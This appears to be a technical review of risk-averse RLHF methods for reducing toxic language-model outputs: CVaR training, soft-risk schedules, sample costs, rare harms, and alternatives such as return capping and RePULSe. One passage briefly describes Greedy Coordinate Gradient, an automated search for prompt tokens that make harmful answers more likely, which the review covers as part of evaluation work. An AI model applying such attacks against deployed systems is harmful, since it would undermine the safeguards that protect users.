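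Greenberg and colleagues give an example with α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400. A batch then has 100 barrier outcomes on average, and escape requires fewer than 20. The probability of escape is at most exp(−32), or about 10⁻¹⁴, in a single step and below 10⁻⁷ over a million steps. Larger batches make escape less likely, because their empirical quantile is closer to the true one.

The bound is weaker for RA-RLHF's smaller batches. If the Jigsaw run had used α = 0.2 from the first of its 288 iterations, with 128 rollouts per batch, the probability of escaping a barrier of width 0.4 would be at most about 1%. For a width of 0.35, the bound is about 90%, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem also assumes the exact CVaR gradient, which RA-RLHF doesn't use.

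### Could toxicity scores have a flat tail?

Barriers occur easily when scores take only a few values. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) show this in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, using a version of the maze where every episode that reaches neither the target nor the risky square gets the same low score. They note that analyses that assume continuous rewards often overlook the problem.

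The equivalent for toxicity is a binary label. Suppose the classifier returns 0 for toxic text and 1 for clean text, and a fraction p of the completions is toxic. If p is larger than α, the whole tail is toxic, so CVaR is 0 and its gradient vanishes. If p is smaller than α, the tail contains all the toxic completions and some clean ones, and CVaR is 1 − p/α. The mean is 1 − p, so in this case any change that raises one raises the other. With a binary label, CVaR training therefore either gets no gradient from the classifier or is equivalent to ordinary RLHF, apart from its balance with the KL penalty. If we take the tail separately for each prompt, the classifier gives no signal on the prompts where the model is toxic more often than α.

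Using a probability as the toxicity score can cause nearly the same problem. Classifiers usually compute an unbounded raw output and then convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. Raw outputs of 5 and 8 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, so a gap of 3 shrinks to less than 0.01. If many completions are that toxic, the scores in the tail are almost equal.

The scores in RA-RLHF's toxicity experiments have such gaps. The four Jigsaw completions that Chaudhary and colleagues print score −3.47, −2.49, 0.49 and 1.36. With scores this finely graded, a true barrier wider than α is hard to imagine. The sentiment scores are closer together. In the test set, 1,806 prompts from negative reviews score below −2.8, but the lowest example in the paper is only −3.05. If the scores of their completions cluster in the same way, the worst scores in a sentiment batch may differ little.

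RA-RLHF would respond to a flat tail differently from the exact update because it whitens the advantages, which restores the size of small score differences as long as they are larger than the noise. If the kept scores were all equal, the only remaining differences would come from the KL penalty and the critic's errors. Whitening would magnify those, so the model would keep changing for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

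A language model also starts in a much better position than the maze agent, which must make about a dozen correct moves before it benefits from the long path. A pretrained model already continues many prompts acceptably, and the supervised fine-tuning before RA-RLHF improves it further. Chaudhary and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as one of two ways to ensure that the model learns from good outputs. But it had little effect on the hardest prompts. It raised the average completion score from −2.61 to −2.47 on the lowest-scoring sentiment prompts, and lowered it from 1.66 to 1.15 on the corresponding RealToxicityPrompts prompts.

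### The soft-risk schedule

The second way is to begin with the whole batch. In the original schedule of Greenberg and colleagues, the risk level at step m of M is

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)·m/(ρM))

The risk level starts near 1, where training is almost the same as maximising the mean, and falls linearly to the target α at step ρM. A barrier can't be wider than 1, so the early updates always include some outcomes from above it. Greenberg and colleagues set ρ to 0.8, so the risk level stays at α for the last fifth of training. The objective no longer changes during that period, so training can converge. They describe the linear schedule as a heuristic and leave better-tuned schedules to future work.

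Chaudhary and colleagues add a warm start of i₀ iterations on the full batch. The number of rollouts kept at iteration i, B₀, is then

- B for i ≤ i₀
- ⌈B·(1 − (1 − α)·(i − i₀)/(⌈ρM⌉ − i₀))⌉ for i between i₀ and ⌈ρM⌉
- ⌈αB⌉ for i ≥ ⌈ρM⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The sentiment run has B = 128, M = 194, α = 0.4, i₀ = 30 and ρ = 0.95. The decline therefore ends at iteration 185, because 0.95 × 194 is 184.3. Each iteration between 30 and 185 lowers the kept fraction by 0.6/155, or about 0.4 percentage points:

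| Iteration | Rollouts kept | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 128 | 100% |
| 60 | 114 | 89% |
| 100 | 94 | 73% |
| 140 | 74 | 58% |
| 185–194 | 52 | 41% |

The paper describes the model as having a risk level of 40%, but it trains on the worst 40% of each batch only in the last 10 of 194 iterations. Averaged over the run, it trains on the worst 73%. The Jigsaw run has a target of 20% but reaches it only in the last 15 of 288 iterations, and its average is 62%.

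For most of training, RA-RLHF differs from ordinary RLHF mainly by leaving out the best completions. At iteration 100 of the sentiment run, it drops the top 27% of the batch and trains on the rest, which still includes many acceptable completions. Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF's average classifier score gradually improves on RLHF's once the batch starts to shrink, more clearly for sentiment than for Jigsaw. Part of the gain seems to appear while the risk level is still mild.

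### Does the schedule help?

In the Guarded Maze, the agent learned the long path only when Greenberg and colleagues combined the schedule with a cross-entropy sampler, which makes dangerous conditions, such as the presence of a guard, more common during training. With only the sampler, the updates still left out long-path episodes, as they did under standard CVaR training. With only the schedule, the updates included those episodes, but the agent learned the short path.

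The schedule alone failed because of its timing. While α′ was high, the agent tried both paths but judged them by something close to the average, which favours the short one. By the time α′ was low enough to penalise the guard's charges, the agent had stopped trying the long path. Starting from a fully trained ordinary policy had the same drawback. The combination also beat each part alone, on both the mean and CVaR, in two other simulations, one of driving behind an erratic car and one of allocating servers.

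RA-RLHF uses the schedule without the sampler, the variant that failed in the maze. Its nearest substitute for the sampler is a training set in which 30% of the prefixes are toxic, but that share doesn't adapt to the model's current weaknesses. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Return Capping* that a gradual schedule can leave a policy stuck at the best average behaviour when the best risk-averse behaviour is very different. This seems less likely with toxicity, since a politer completion usually improves both the average and the tail. But if the two objectives favour much the same behaviour, a risk-averse objective also offers less benefit.

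The only direct evidence from a language model is a small comparison on the sentiment task. With α = 0.4, Chaudhary and colleagues found an average test score of 1.62 after a warm start of 1 iteration and 1.57 after 30. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, fell from 47.0 to 46.3. The longer warm start thus gave a slightly lower score and slightly more fluent text, but these differences are too small to interpret with any confidence. Across three training seeds, the standard deviation of RA-RLHF's score on the hardest sentiment prompts was 0.51, ten times the gap in average score between the two warm starts.

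Shortening the warm start to 1 also changes the schedule very little. By iteration 30, the batch has shrunk to 116 rollouts, compared with 128 under the longer warm start. That gap of 12 is the largest in training, and by iteration 100 it has narrowed to 7, with batches of 87 and 94. Both runs spend most of their time between the mean and the target level.

All four settings with reported test scores use ρ = 0.95, so none tests a hard cut, in which the batch would be only 52 rollouts from the first iteration onward. Chaudhary and colleagues plot several schedules in an appendix and conclude that a low α, a short warm start and a high ρ make training more aggressive, with higher scores and higher perplexity. The reported test scores can't support the claim about ρ because ρ is the same in all four settings. Under their formula, a higher ρ makes the batch shrink more slowly, so it should make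 training less aggressive.

Mead and colleagues ran the closest test of a hard cut. One of their baselines, CVaR-PPO, updates both the policy and the critic on only the worst α fraction of episodes from the start, which is essentially RA-RLHF without the schedule or the KL penalty. They tested it in a version of the Guarded Maze without the 32-point limit on step penalties. That limit makes it easier for CVaR training to settle on doing nothing, because an agent that avoids both the guard and the target then has a better CVaR than one that takes the short path. Even without the limit, only two of six CVaR-PPO runs at α = 0.05 found the long path. One took the short path, and three never learned to reach the target. No run with the exact CVaR gradient reached the target.

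CVaR-PPO did better at α = 0.2. It consistently found the safe path in a simpler grid maze, though it took about twice as many steps as the method Mead and colleagues propose. In a lunar-landing simulation at the same level, it learned to land on the safe side but then stopped improving, which they attribute to blindness to success. RA-RLHF's targets of 0.2 and 0.4 are at the milder end of this range, and its starting model is already competent, so a hard cut might have worked about as well as the schedule. Nobody has reported trying it with RA-RLHF.

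### Ways to avoid blindness without a schedule

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap the high scores, as in the whole-batch form of the exact update. They prove that maximising the average capped score gives the best CVaR policy if the cap equals that policy's VaR. They don't know this value in advance, so they estimate it from recent batches and set a minimum cap slightly above the score of an agent that does nothing. In their maze, an agent that never reaches the target loses about 160 points, and the minimum cap is −151. At that cap, a successful episode counts as −151, about 10 points better than a failure, so the update reinforces it. All six runs found the long path. When they set the minimum much higher, agents tended to settle on the short path because the capped score still rewarded a quicker route.

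Luo and colleagues instead blend the risk-averse policy with an ordinary one, in proportions that depend on the agent's situation. The ordinary policy reaches the target often enough to raise the lowest scores, so the tail is no longer flat. This works best when cautious and ordinary behaviour agree in most situations. The two conflict in Mead and colleagues' lunar-landing test, and there the blend learned only the ordinary behaviour.

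*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* adds a term to the objective that raises the quantiles within the tail and can learn from all episodes. In another version of the maze, with α = 0.1 and only 20 episodes per update, the standard CVaR gradient again failed because of a flat tail, while the new method quickly learned the safe path. Return capping also scored high but didn't find the safe path in every run.

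These three methods were developed for games and control tasks. For language models, Liu and colleagues replace the gradual decline with random sampling. In every training round, they draw a new risk level for each prompt and give it to the model as an input. If the range of levels includes mild ones, the model keeps learning from good completions throughout training, whereas RA-RLHF uses fewer of them as its batch shrinks.

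## How many samples are wasted, and how rare a harm can training reach?

Near the end of a Jigsaw run, RA-RLHF generates and scores 128 rollouts per iteration but trains on only 26. The waste over the whole run is moderate because the soft-risk schedule trains on more rollouts in earlier iterations. Rare harm is a harder problem. If a model produces something severely harmful once in 10,000 completions, almost no batch contains an example for any selection rule to choose.

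### Counting the discarded rollouts

Greenberg and colleagues say that α is often between 0.01 and 0.05 in risk-averse reinforcement learning, so a hard cut discards 95% to 99% of what the model generates. RA-RLHF discards much less. The following totals come from applying its schedule to the settings that Chaudhary and colleagues published:

| | Sentiment | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Target risk level α | 0.4 | 0.2 |
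| Rollouts generated | 24,832 | 36,864 |
| Kept in the 30 warm-start iterations | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| Kept while the batch shrinks | 13,882 | 18,784 |
| Kept at the target level | 520 | 390 |
| Total kept | 18,242 (73%) | 23,014 (62%) |
| A hard cut at α would keep | 10,088 (41%) | 7,488 (20%) |

RA-RLHF saves samples mainly by being less risk-averse than its α suggests. In the Jigsaw run, fewer than 2% of the rollouts used for training come from batches cut to the target of 20%.

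### What a discarded rollout costs

Discarding a rollout wastes the compute used to generate and score it but saves the compute needed to update on it. Generation is slow because the model produces the 32 tokens of a Jigsaw completion one at a time. The update is also compute-intensive because PPO makes four passes over each kept rollout and computes gradients on every pass.

Let g be the compute needed to generate and score one rollout, and u the compute needed to update on it. Ordinary RLHF uses g + u for every rollout it trains on, while a hard cut uses g/α + u. If g = u, a hard cut at α = 0.2 triples the compute per training example, and one at α = 0.01 multiplies it by about 50.

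For a fixed number of iterations, though, discarding rollouts reduces the compute needed for training. RA-RLHF and RLHF each generate 36,864 Jigsaw rollouts, but RA-RLHF uses 38% fewer of them in its updates. Both methods take 1,152 gradient steps, so the drawback is that each RA-RLHF step uses fewer examples.

A developer who wants full-sized updates must either generate more samples or update less often. Mead and colleagues faced this choice when they compared methods on an equal number of simulated steps. In their driving task, return capping, which keeps every episode, had 400 updates of 1,000 steps each. Their CVaR version of PPO had 200 updates of 2,000 steps each, and the exact CVaR gradient had 66 updates of 6,000 steps each.

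### Noise grows as the tail shrinks

The exact CVaR gradient weights each tail rollout by 1/α and every other rollout by zero. As α shrinks, the estimate depends on fewer, larger terms, so it varies more from batch to batch.

The normal example of Tamar and colleagues, in which the true gradient is 1 at every risk level, shows how much. The table gives the standard error of the estimate from 128 completions, assuming that the threshold is known exactly:

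| α | Standard error, ordinary sampling | Completions needed for a standard error of 0.125 | Standard error, all 128 drawn from the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 128 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 750 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | about 2,900 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.31 | about 14,100 | 0.10 |

At α = 0.01, the noise is larger than the gradient. About 28% of batches contain no completion below the threshold and so produce no update, and many of the others overshoot.

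The last column shows how much training would gain if it could sample only tail completions. By Proposition 1 of Greenberg and colleagues, this always reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/α. To see why, let h be one component of a tail rollout's contribution, (R − q)·∇log π, and let μ and s be the means of h and h² over the tail.

- Under ordinary sampling, a rollout contributes h/α with probability α and zero otherwise, so its variance is s/α − μ².
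- Under tail sampling, every rollout contributes h, so its variance is s − μ².

Multiplying the variance under ordinary sampling by α gives s − αμ², which is at least s − μ², the variance under tail sampling. Tail sampling therefore reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. In the normal example, the variance falls by a factor of about 34 at that α.

The proposition describes an ideal case, because sampling exactly from the tail requires knowing in advance which rollouts will score badly. It also assumes that the error in the estimated quantile is negligible. Greenberg and colleagues accept that a practical sampler gains less than the full factor.

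### Harms too rare to appear in a batch

Suppose a model produces a severely harmful completion, such as a credible threat, once in 10,000 samples. A batch of 128 has a 98.7% chance (0.9999¹²⁸) of containing none. The worst 20% of such a batch still includes 26 rollouts, but they contain only ordinary rudeness or mildly negative text. Over the whole Jigsaw run, the model would generate three or four severe completions.

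When a severe completion does turn up, RA-RLHF keeps it. Late in training it is one of 26 examples instead of one of 128, so it counts for more, but selecting the tail doesn't make severe completions appear more often.

More samples would not be enough, because harm this rare barely affects the objective. At α = 0.2, completions with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 make up only 0.05% of the tail. If they score −10 and the rest of the tail averages −2, turning all of them into typical tail completions raises CVaR by 0.004. Raising the scores of the other tail completions by 0.004 each would raise CVaR by about as much.

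Chaudhary and colleagues say they want to reduce "rare but high-stakes events", but their risk levels of 0.2 and 0.4 cover the worst 20% and 40% of outputs. Targeting a harm of 1 in 10,000 would require α near 0.0001. The exact gradient needs at least two rollouts in the tail, so each batch would need more than 10,000 rollouts. The entire Jigsaw run had enough rollouts for three such updates. To keep 26 tail rollouts per batch, as RA-RLHF does at its target level, the run would need about 75 million rollouts, 2,000 times as many as it used.

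Harm at this frequency matters once many people use a model. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that deployed models may answer billions of queries, so even a failure rate of one in a million is a large risk. A billion queries would produce 1,000 such failures. At one failure per million, a training run the size of the Jigsaw one would have a 96% chance of containing none.

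Training on mild toxicity may still reduce severe toxicity. Zhao and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model samples it. Otherwise the probability falls only if training makes other outputs more likely or if training on similar text generalises to it. Their preliminary tests on a small model give some evidence of generalisation. They subtracted a fixed penalty from every score below a threshold and then counted outputs scoring below −5. A threshold of −3 worked better than a threshold of −5, even though they were counting only outputs below −5. (Their appendix omits the minus signs.) A tail of mildly bad text can therefore help reduce rarer and worse text, although a threat and a rude remark may differ in more than severity.

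### Choosing harder prompts

The cross-entropy sampler of Greenberg and colleagues, which makes dangerous conditions more common during training, has to learn which conditions lead to the lowest scores. Each training step, with 400 episodes, goes as follows:

1. Draw 80 sets of conditions from their original distribution and 320 from the sampler's current distribution, and run an episode under each.
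2. Calculate the α-quantile of the scores in the 80 original episodes and the 20% quantile of the scores in the sampler's own episodes. Use the higher of the two as a cutoff.
3. Refit the sampler's distribution to the conditions of the episodes that scored at or below the cutoff.
4. Update the agent, weighting each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler.

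The 20% quantile gives the sampler enough episodes to learn from until it can reach the true tail. The 80 original episodes cover the full range of conditions, in case different conditions become dangerous as the agent changes.

The weights in step 4 keep the agent from training for a world harsher than the real one. If the sampler raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 80%, each guarded episode gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each unguarded one gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The expected gradient stays the same, but it is estimated from four times as many guarded episodes. Greenberg and colleagues clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5 so that no single episode dominates an update.

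In their driving simulation, the car ahead has a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each decision, and α is 0.01. The sampler learned to produce more emergency brakes and turns, until the average training score matched the average of the worst 1% of normal episodes. The sampler and the soft-risk schedule together reduced the CVaR of the driving cost by 28% compared with the baselines.

Luo and colleagues object that such a sampler needs control over the environment, which many reinforcement learning problems don't allow. This objection is weak for language models, because the prompt is the main condition and developers choose the prompts. RA-RLHF doesn't include a sampler, although Chaudhary and colleagues had much of what they needed to build one. Their expression for the CVaR gradient includes the weights from step 4, and they grouped low-scoring test prompts into eight clusters by content,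 but only to describe them.

How much a prompt sampler could help depends on how the harm is spread across prompts. Suppose 1 in 10,000 completions is severe and all the severe ones come from 1% of the prompts, so the rate on those prompts is 1 in 100. A sampler that gave those prompts half of a 128-rollout batch would find a severe completion in 47% of batches, compared with 1.3% without it. The correct weight for these prompts would be 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, but clipping would raise it to 0.2, so they would count ten times as much as they should under the original objective. A developer worried about severe harm might accept that distortion.

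Choosing prompts doesn't help if the harm is equally rare on every prompt, because the harm then depends on which tokens the model happens to sample. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for any task in which the conditions (here, the prompts) explain only part of the randomness.

### Putting the good rollouts back

Return capping and mixture policies both avoid blindness to success, which arises when a hard cut throws away the good rollouts, but neither makes rare harm more frequent in training.

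Mead and colleagues prove that return capping can give the best CVaR policy when the cap equals that policy's VaR. For any policy, the worst α fraction of outcomes contributes at most α times the policy's CVaR to the average capped score, and the remaining outcomes contribute at most (1 − α) times the cap. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so no policy has a higher average, and any policy that ties with it must have the same CVaR.

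After each update, the method moves its estimate of the right cap part of the way towards the latest batch's VaR (20% of the way in the mazes). Mead and colleagues show that any policy's CVaR is a safe minimum for the cap, because it can't exceed the best policy's VaR. For a language model, the starting model's CVaR could therefore serve as the minimum. Most of the change to RLHF would be a single line of code, since the classifier's score arrives only at the end of a completion.

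Return capping also did better in their other tasks. In a betting game with six rounds and an 80% chance of winning each, policies trained with the exact CVaR gradient at α = 0.2 learned to bet almost nothing. Those trained with return capping learned to bet profitably and also beat the CVaR version of PPO (CVaR-PPO). In the driving task at α = 0.05, return capping and CVaR-PPO performed about equally well in successful runs, but two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the destination.

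Capping reduces noise much less than the number of recovered rollouts suggests. In the normal example, using the mean capped score as the baseline lowers the variance of the exact gradient by about 16% at α = 0.2 and by only 4% at α = 0.05, far short of getting five or twenty times as much out of each batch. The reduction is small because all completions above the cap get the same score, so they carry little information about how to improve the tail. The better reason to use capping is that successful completions still receive some reinforcement.

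The mixture policy of Luo and colleagues puts the discarded episodes to a different use. At each state s, it chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) = w(s)·π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s))·πₙ(a|s)

where πₙ is an ordinary policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and the weight w(s) is between 0 and 1. The worst α fraction of episodes trains π′ and w, while πₙ learns to maximise the average score from a store of all past episodes. In their maze, the trained weight was high only around the starting square, where the agent has to choose the long path. After that, the ordinary policy took over.

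A toxicity version might use an ordinary model to write most of each sentence and a cautious one to take over at the words where the sentence could turn into an insult. This would require running both models for every token, unless the developer could train a single model to imitate the pair. Zhao and colleagues also note that both parts of the mixture are trained to score well, so neither searches for bad outputs. They expect the method to stall on rare harms much as ordinary training does.

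### Training a second model to find bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, increases the supply of bad outputs directly by training a second language model to produce them. It is the only one of these remedies that its developers tested on language models. The others come from work on games and control tasks.

The second model, called the proposal, learns to imitate a distorted version of the main model. The distorted version gives completion y a probability proportional to

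π(y|x)·exp(−kR)

where k is positive and controls the strength of the distortion. Suppose the main model produces a completion with a score of −4 once in 10,000 times and otherwise scores 3. With k = 1, the bad completion's share rises from 0.01% to 10%. With k = 2, it rises to 99%. Because the formula includes π, the proposal concentrates on bad text that the main model might plausibly write, and its target changes as the main model improves.

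In each training step, the proposal generates several completions per prompt. Each completion's weight is its target value, π(y|x)·exp(−kR), divided by its probability under the proposal, and the weights for each prompt are scaled to sum to one. This partly corrects for the proposal's errors, since a completion that the proposal produces too often gets less weight. The weighted completions are used to improve the proposal and to train the main model to make that text less likely. The main model is also trained in the usual way on its own completions, which protects its average score.

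The proposal is trained to minimise the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises missing any kind of bad output in the target. The reverse KL divergence would let it produce only one reliable insult and miss every other kind of bad output.

Zhao and colleagues show that if the main model acted as its own proposal, the extra term would amount to subtracting an exponential penalty from low scores, scaled separately for each prompt. The expected update would be the same as with a perfect proposal. The second model's contribution is to supply examples, an approach that Proposition 1 also supports.

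Zhao and colleagues first updated the main model on the bad completions with an ordinary policy gradient, using the mean score of those completions as the baseline. The model quickly learned to produce bad outputs, because the update reinforced the bad completions that scored above the mean. They solved the problem by lowering the probability of all the sampled bad completions, and found that a much higher baseline had essentially the same effect. RA-RLHF has a similar weakness when it centres its advantages on the kept rollouts, but the danger is smaller because a tail of 20% to 40% contains many acceptable completions and the early updates use the whole batch.

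### How well the proposal works

The first RePULSe experiment was small enough to measure the probability of rare outputs exactly. DistilGPT2 continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swearwords. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the total probability of bad outputs, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average score. The test used no KL penalty, and the trained model's typical outputs included "member member", so the result is little evidence of how the method would affect useful text.

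The larger experiments used two instruction-tuned models and 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest completion | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Training seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test completions per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
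| Tail used for CVaR | Worst 0.01% | Worst 0.3% |

Because RePULSe samples from two models, each update takes about twice as much compute, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between the average score (after the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad outputs. In the first setting, the advantage appeared only among models that rarely produced bad outputs. The results were similar when the researchers measured CVaR.

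Zhao and colleagues chose the CVaR levels so that the tail would contain scores about as low as those they counted as bad. Bad outputs were therefore on the order of 1 in 10,000 in the first setting. Training there used batches of 250 completions, so only about 2% of ordinary batches would contain a completion from the worst 0.01%. RA-RLHF's risk levels cannot target harms nearly this rare. However, the measurement is fragile because it uses only five completions per trained model, the worst 0.01% of 50,000 test completions.

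They also attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for tokens that, when added to a prompt, make a chosen harmful answer more likely. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 completions scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts.

Zhao and colleagues did not include RA-RLHF in their comparison, but they regard it as a variant of one of their baselines. That baseline uses the same extra term as RePULSe but takes its bad completions from the main model. RePULSe beat it when bad outputs were rare, which suggests that the learned proposal matters. Unlike RA-RLHF, though, the baseline looks for bad completions separately for each prompt, lowers the probability of all of them, and continues to learn from every rollout.

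The advantage also depends on training for long enough. Zhao and colleagues used strong KL penalties so that the models would nearly converge within their compute budget. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind methods that had made twice as many updates. The researchers expect RePULSe to overtake those methods eventually, but they didn't have enough compute to check. The proposal also needs some bad outputs to learn from before it can supply more, and a well-trained starting model may produce too few at first.

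A proposal that searches for low scores will also find the scoring model's mistakes. Nonsense and irrelevant answers often scored poorly too, so Zhao and colleagues set thresholds strict enough to exclude most of them. With a toxicity classifier, the same search could turn up harmless sentences about gay people or in African American English, and training would then teach the main model to avoid them. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a capable proposal, because it is trained to produce harmful text, could do serious damage if someone leaked or stole it.

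## What did the experiments on toxic prefixes find?

On the hardest prompts, RA-RLHF outscored ordinary RLHF and every other baseline in all three tasks that Chaudhary and colleagues tested (NeurIPS 2024). Its lead over RLHF was 0.36 on Jigsaw and 0.27 on RealToxicityPrompts, more than three times the spread between training runs. Its lead on film reviews was 0.72, but those runs varied so much that the difference could be luck. These are early results on small, older models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Liu and colleagues have since retrained RA-RLHF on newer ones.

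### Tasks, models and baselines

In each task, the model continues a fragment of human-written text and a classifier scores the result. One task uses film reviews from IMDB, which the model should continue positively no matter how negative the opening is.

| | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | up to 64 tokens | up to 8 tokens | up to 32 tokens |
| Completion | up to 48 tokens | up to 32 tokens | 32 tokens |
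| Training items | 25,000 | 36,973 | 57,983 |
| Test items | 25,000 | 7,708 | 8,698 |
| Classifier | distilbert-imdb | toxic-bert | toxic-bert |
| Prompts in the tail | −2.5 or lower | +5 or lower | +5 or lower |

The toxicity tasks use the 70/30 training mix and even test split described earlier. GPT-2 (117 million parameters) is used in all three tasks, and GPT-J (6 billion) only in the review task. The GPT-2 runs were short, averaging 52 minutes for reviews and Jigsaw and 1 hour 43 minutes for RealToxicityPrompts.

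Chaudhary and colleagues compare RA-RLHF with six alternatives:

- the base model without further training
- the base model with "generate positive sentiment" or "generate non-toxic text" added to the prompt
- the supervised model, fine-tuned on clean or positive text
- RLHF, which starts from the supervised model and trains on full batches
- DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities while the model writes
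- Quark, an earlier fine-tuning method

They trained RLHF and RA-RLHF with three random seeds each and tested all the resulting models with one test seed. The supervised model has no measured spread across seeds because changing the seed had no effect in the training script they adapted. They used models published by other researchers for DExperts and Quark.

### What the prompt tail measures

The main test score is the average score of the models' completions for the prompt tail, the test prompts that themselves score worst. To find this tail, Chaudhary and colleagues sample 5,000 test prompts, score each one, and keep those at or below the cutoff in the table. The average fits the concern with worst-case prompts in their slides, but it is not the CVaR of the outputs, because it includes good completions of hard prompts and leaves out bad completions of easy ones.

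Suppose three models each complete ten prompts, four of which are in the tail:

| Model | Scores on tail prompts | Scores on other prompts | Prompt-tail mean | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, 1, 3, 4 | −4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.5 | −3 |
| B | −2, 3, 5, 6 | −4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3 | −3 |
| C | −2, 1, 3, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Model B doubles Model A's prompt-tail mean, although its two worst completions are as bad as A's. Model C fixes A's worst completion, but this doesn't improve its prompt-tail mean because the completion came from a harmless prompt.

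The threshold for reviews selects clearly negative openings. In the test set, 1,822 prompts (about 7%) score below −2.8, and only 16 of them come from positive reviews. Somewhat more prompts score below −2.5.

The +5 cut for toxicity is much looser. Chaudhary and colleagues print two toxic Jigsaw prefixes, with scores of −3.60 and −2.57, both far below the cut. If the scores are toxic-bert's raw outputs with the sign reversed, as their range suggests, +5 corresponds to a toxicity probability of only 0.7%. The "tail" would then include every prompt with a toxicity probability above that level.

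The averages for RealToxicityPrompts give a rough estimate of the tail's size. The base model's completions average 3.58 over all prompts and 1.62 over the tail. If the tail were 10% of the test set, completions of the remaining prompts would average 3.80, although each of those prompts scores above +5 on its own. For those completions to average at least 5, the tail must be at least 42% of the test set. This is not a strict minimum, because completions can be more toxic than their prompts. But half the test prompts are toxic by Perspective's measure, so a tail of roughly half the test set seems likely.

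### Does the score include the prompt?

The classifier probably scores the prompt and completion together. One review prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". RA-RLHF continues with "was fantastic and I loved" and two more sentences of praise, yet the result scores only 0.69. Likewise, the bland continuation about article titles scored 1.36 on Jigsaw, a score that would put a prompt in the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues also say they checked whether the model was repeating positive words to counteract the prompt. Such repetition would help most if the prompt counted towards the score.

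If so, part of each score reflects the prefix, which the model cannot change. Training can improve the score only by teaching the model to write text that outweighs the prefix. Jigsaw completions can be four times as long as their prefixes, while RealToxicityPrompts completions are about the same length as theirs. This may help explain why RLHF raised the Jigsaw tail by 1.35 points but the RealToxicityPrompts tail by only 0.90.

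The review task is also a strange model of safe behaviour, because a review that condemns a film can score better by going on to praise its acting, story and comedy, even though it then contradicts itself. Continuing an insult politely is closer to what a developer would want. After the prefix "YEC is a stupid, unthinking", the RLHF model added "rancid, hateful, and racist website", while the RA-RLHF model added "decision. Be accountable and fix it." Chaudhary and colleagues picked these examples from the tail, so the examples illustrate the intended change but don't show how common it is.

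### Scores on the prompt tail

The table gives the mean completion score for the prompt tail with GPT-2, with the standard deviation across training seeds in brackets:

| Method | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Base model with instruction | −2.60 | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| DExperts | −2.64 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| Supervised | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
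| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 (0.37) | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.56 (0.08) |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 (0.51) | 2.06 (0.06) | 2.83 (0.05) |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from ordinary RLHF. On RealToxicityPrompts, RLHF raised the tail by 0.90, and RA-RLHF added another 0.27. On Jigsaw, the corresponding gains were 1.35 and 0.36. RA-RLHF also raised the average over all prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 on RealToxicityPrompts.

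Three runs per method are enough to separate RA-RLHF from RLHF on toxicity. RA-RLHF leads by about ten standard errors on Jigsaw and five on RealToxicityPrompts. On reviews it leads by only two standard errors, and with so few runs, two equally good methods would differ by that much about one time in eight. These calculations account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test prompts or the randomness of the completions. Those probably matter less, because the base and supervised models' RealToxicityPrompts scores in a second table differ by only 0.04 and 0.06 from those above. That table covers a single seed, and RA-RLHF's lead in it is larger, at 0.39, because RLHF did worse than its average on that seed.

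It is harder to judge how much a lead of this size would matter to a reader. If the scores are raw outputs, as assumed above, 2.56 corresponds to a toxicity probability of 7.2% and 2.83 to 5.6%, while the two Jigsaw scores correspond to 15.5% and 11.3%. These are the probabilities at the mean score, which can differ a good deal from the mean probability. A completion that moves from 4 to 6 adds as much to the mean score as one that moves from −1 to 1, but the first was already harmless. Chaudhary and colleagues don't report how many completions the classifier would label toxic, which would distinguish the two cases.

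Toxicity classifiers also tend to react to swearwords, which adds to the difficulty. Hanu and Thewlis acknowledge that their own models do this in *Detoxify*, the software library that includes toxic-bert. One of the low-scoring Jigsaw prompts that Chaudhary and colleagues print uses an expletive to reassure someone that a comment was very good. A model that avoids swearing would therefore score better on this test even where nobody had been insulted.

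### Why supervised training made one tail worse

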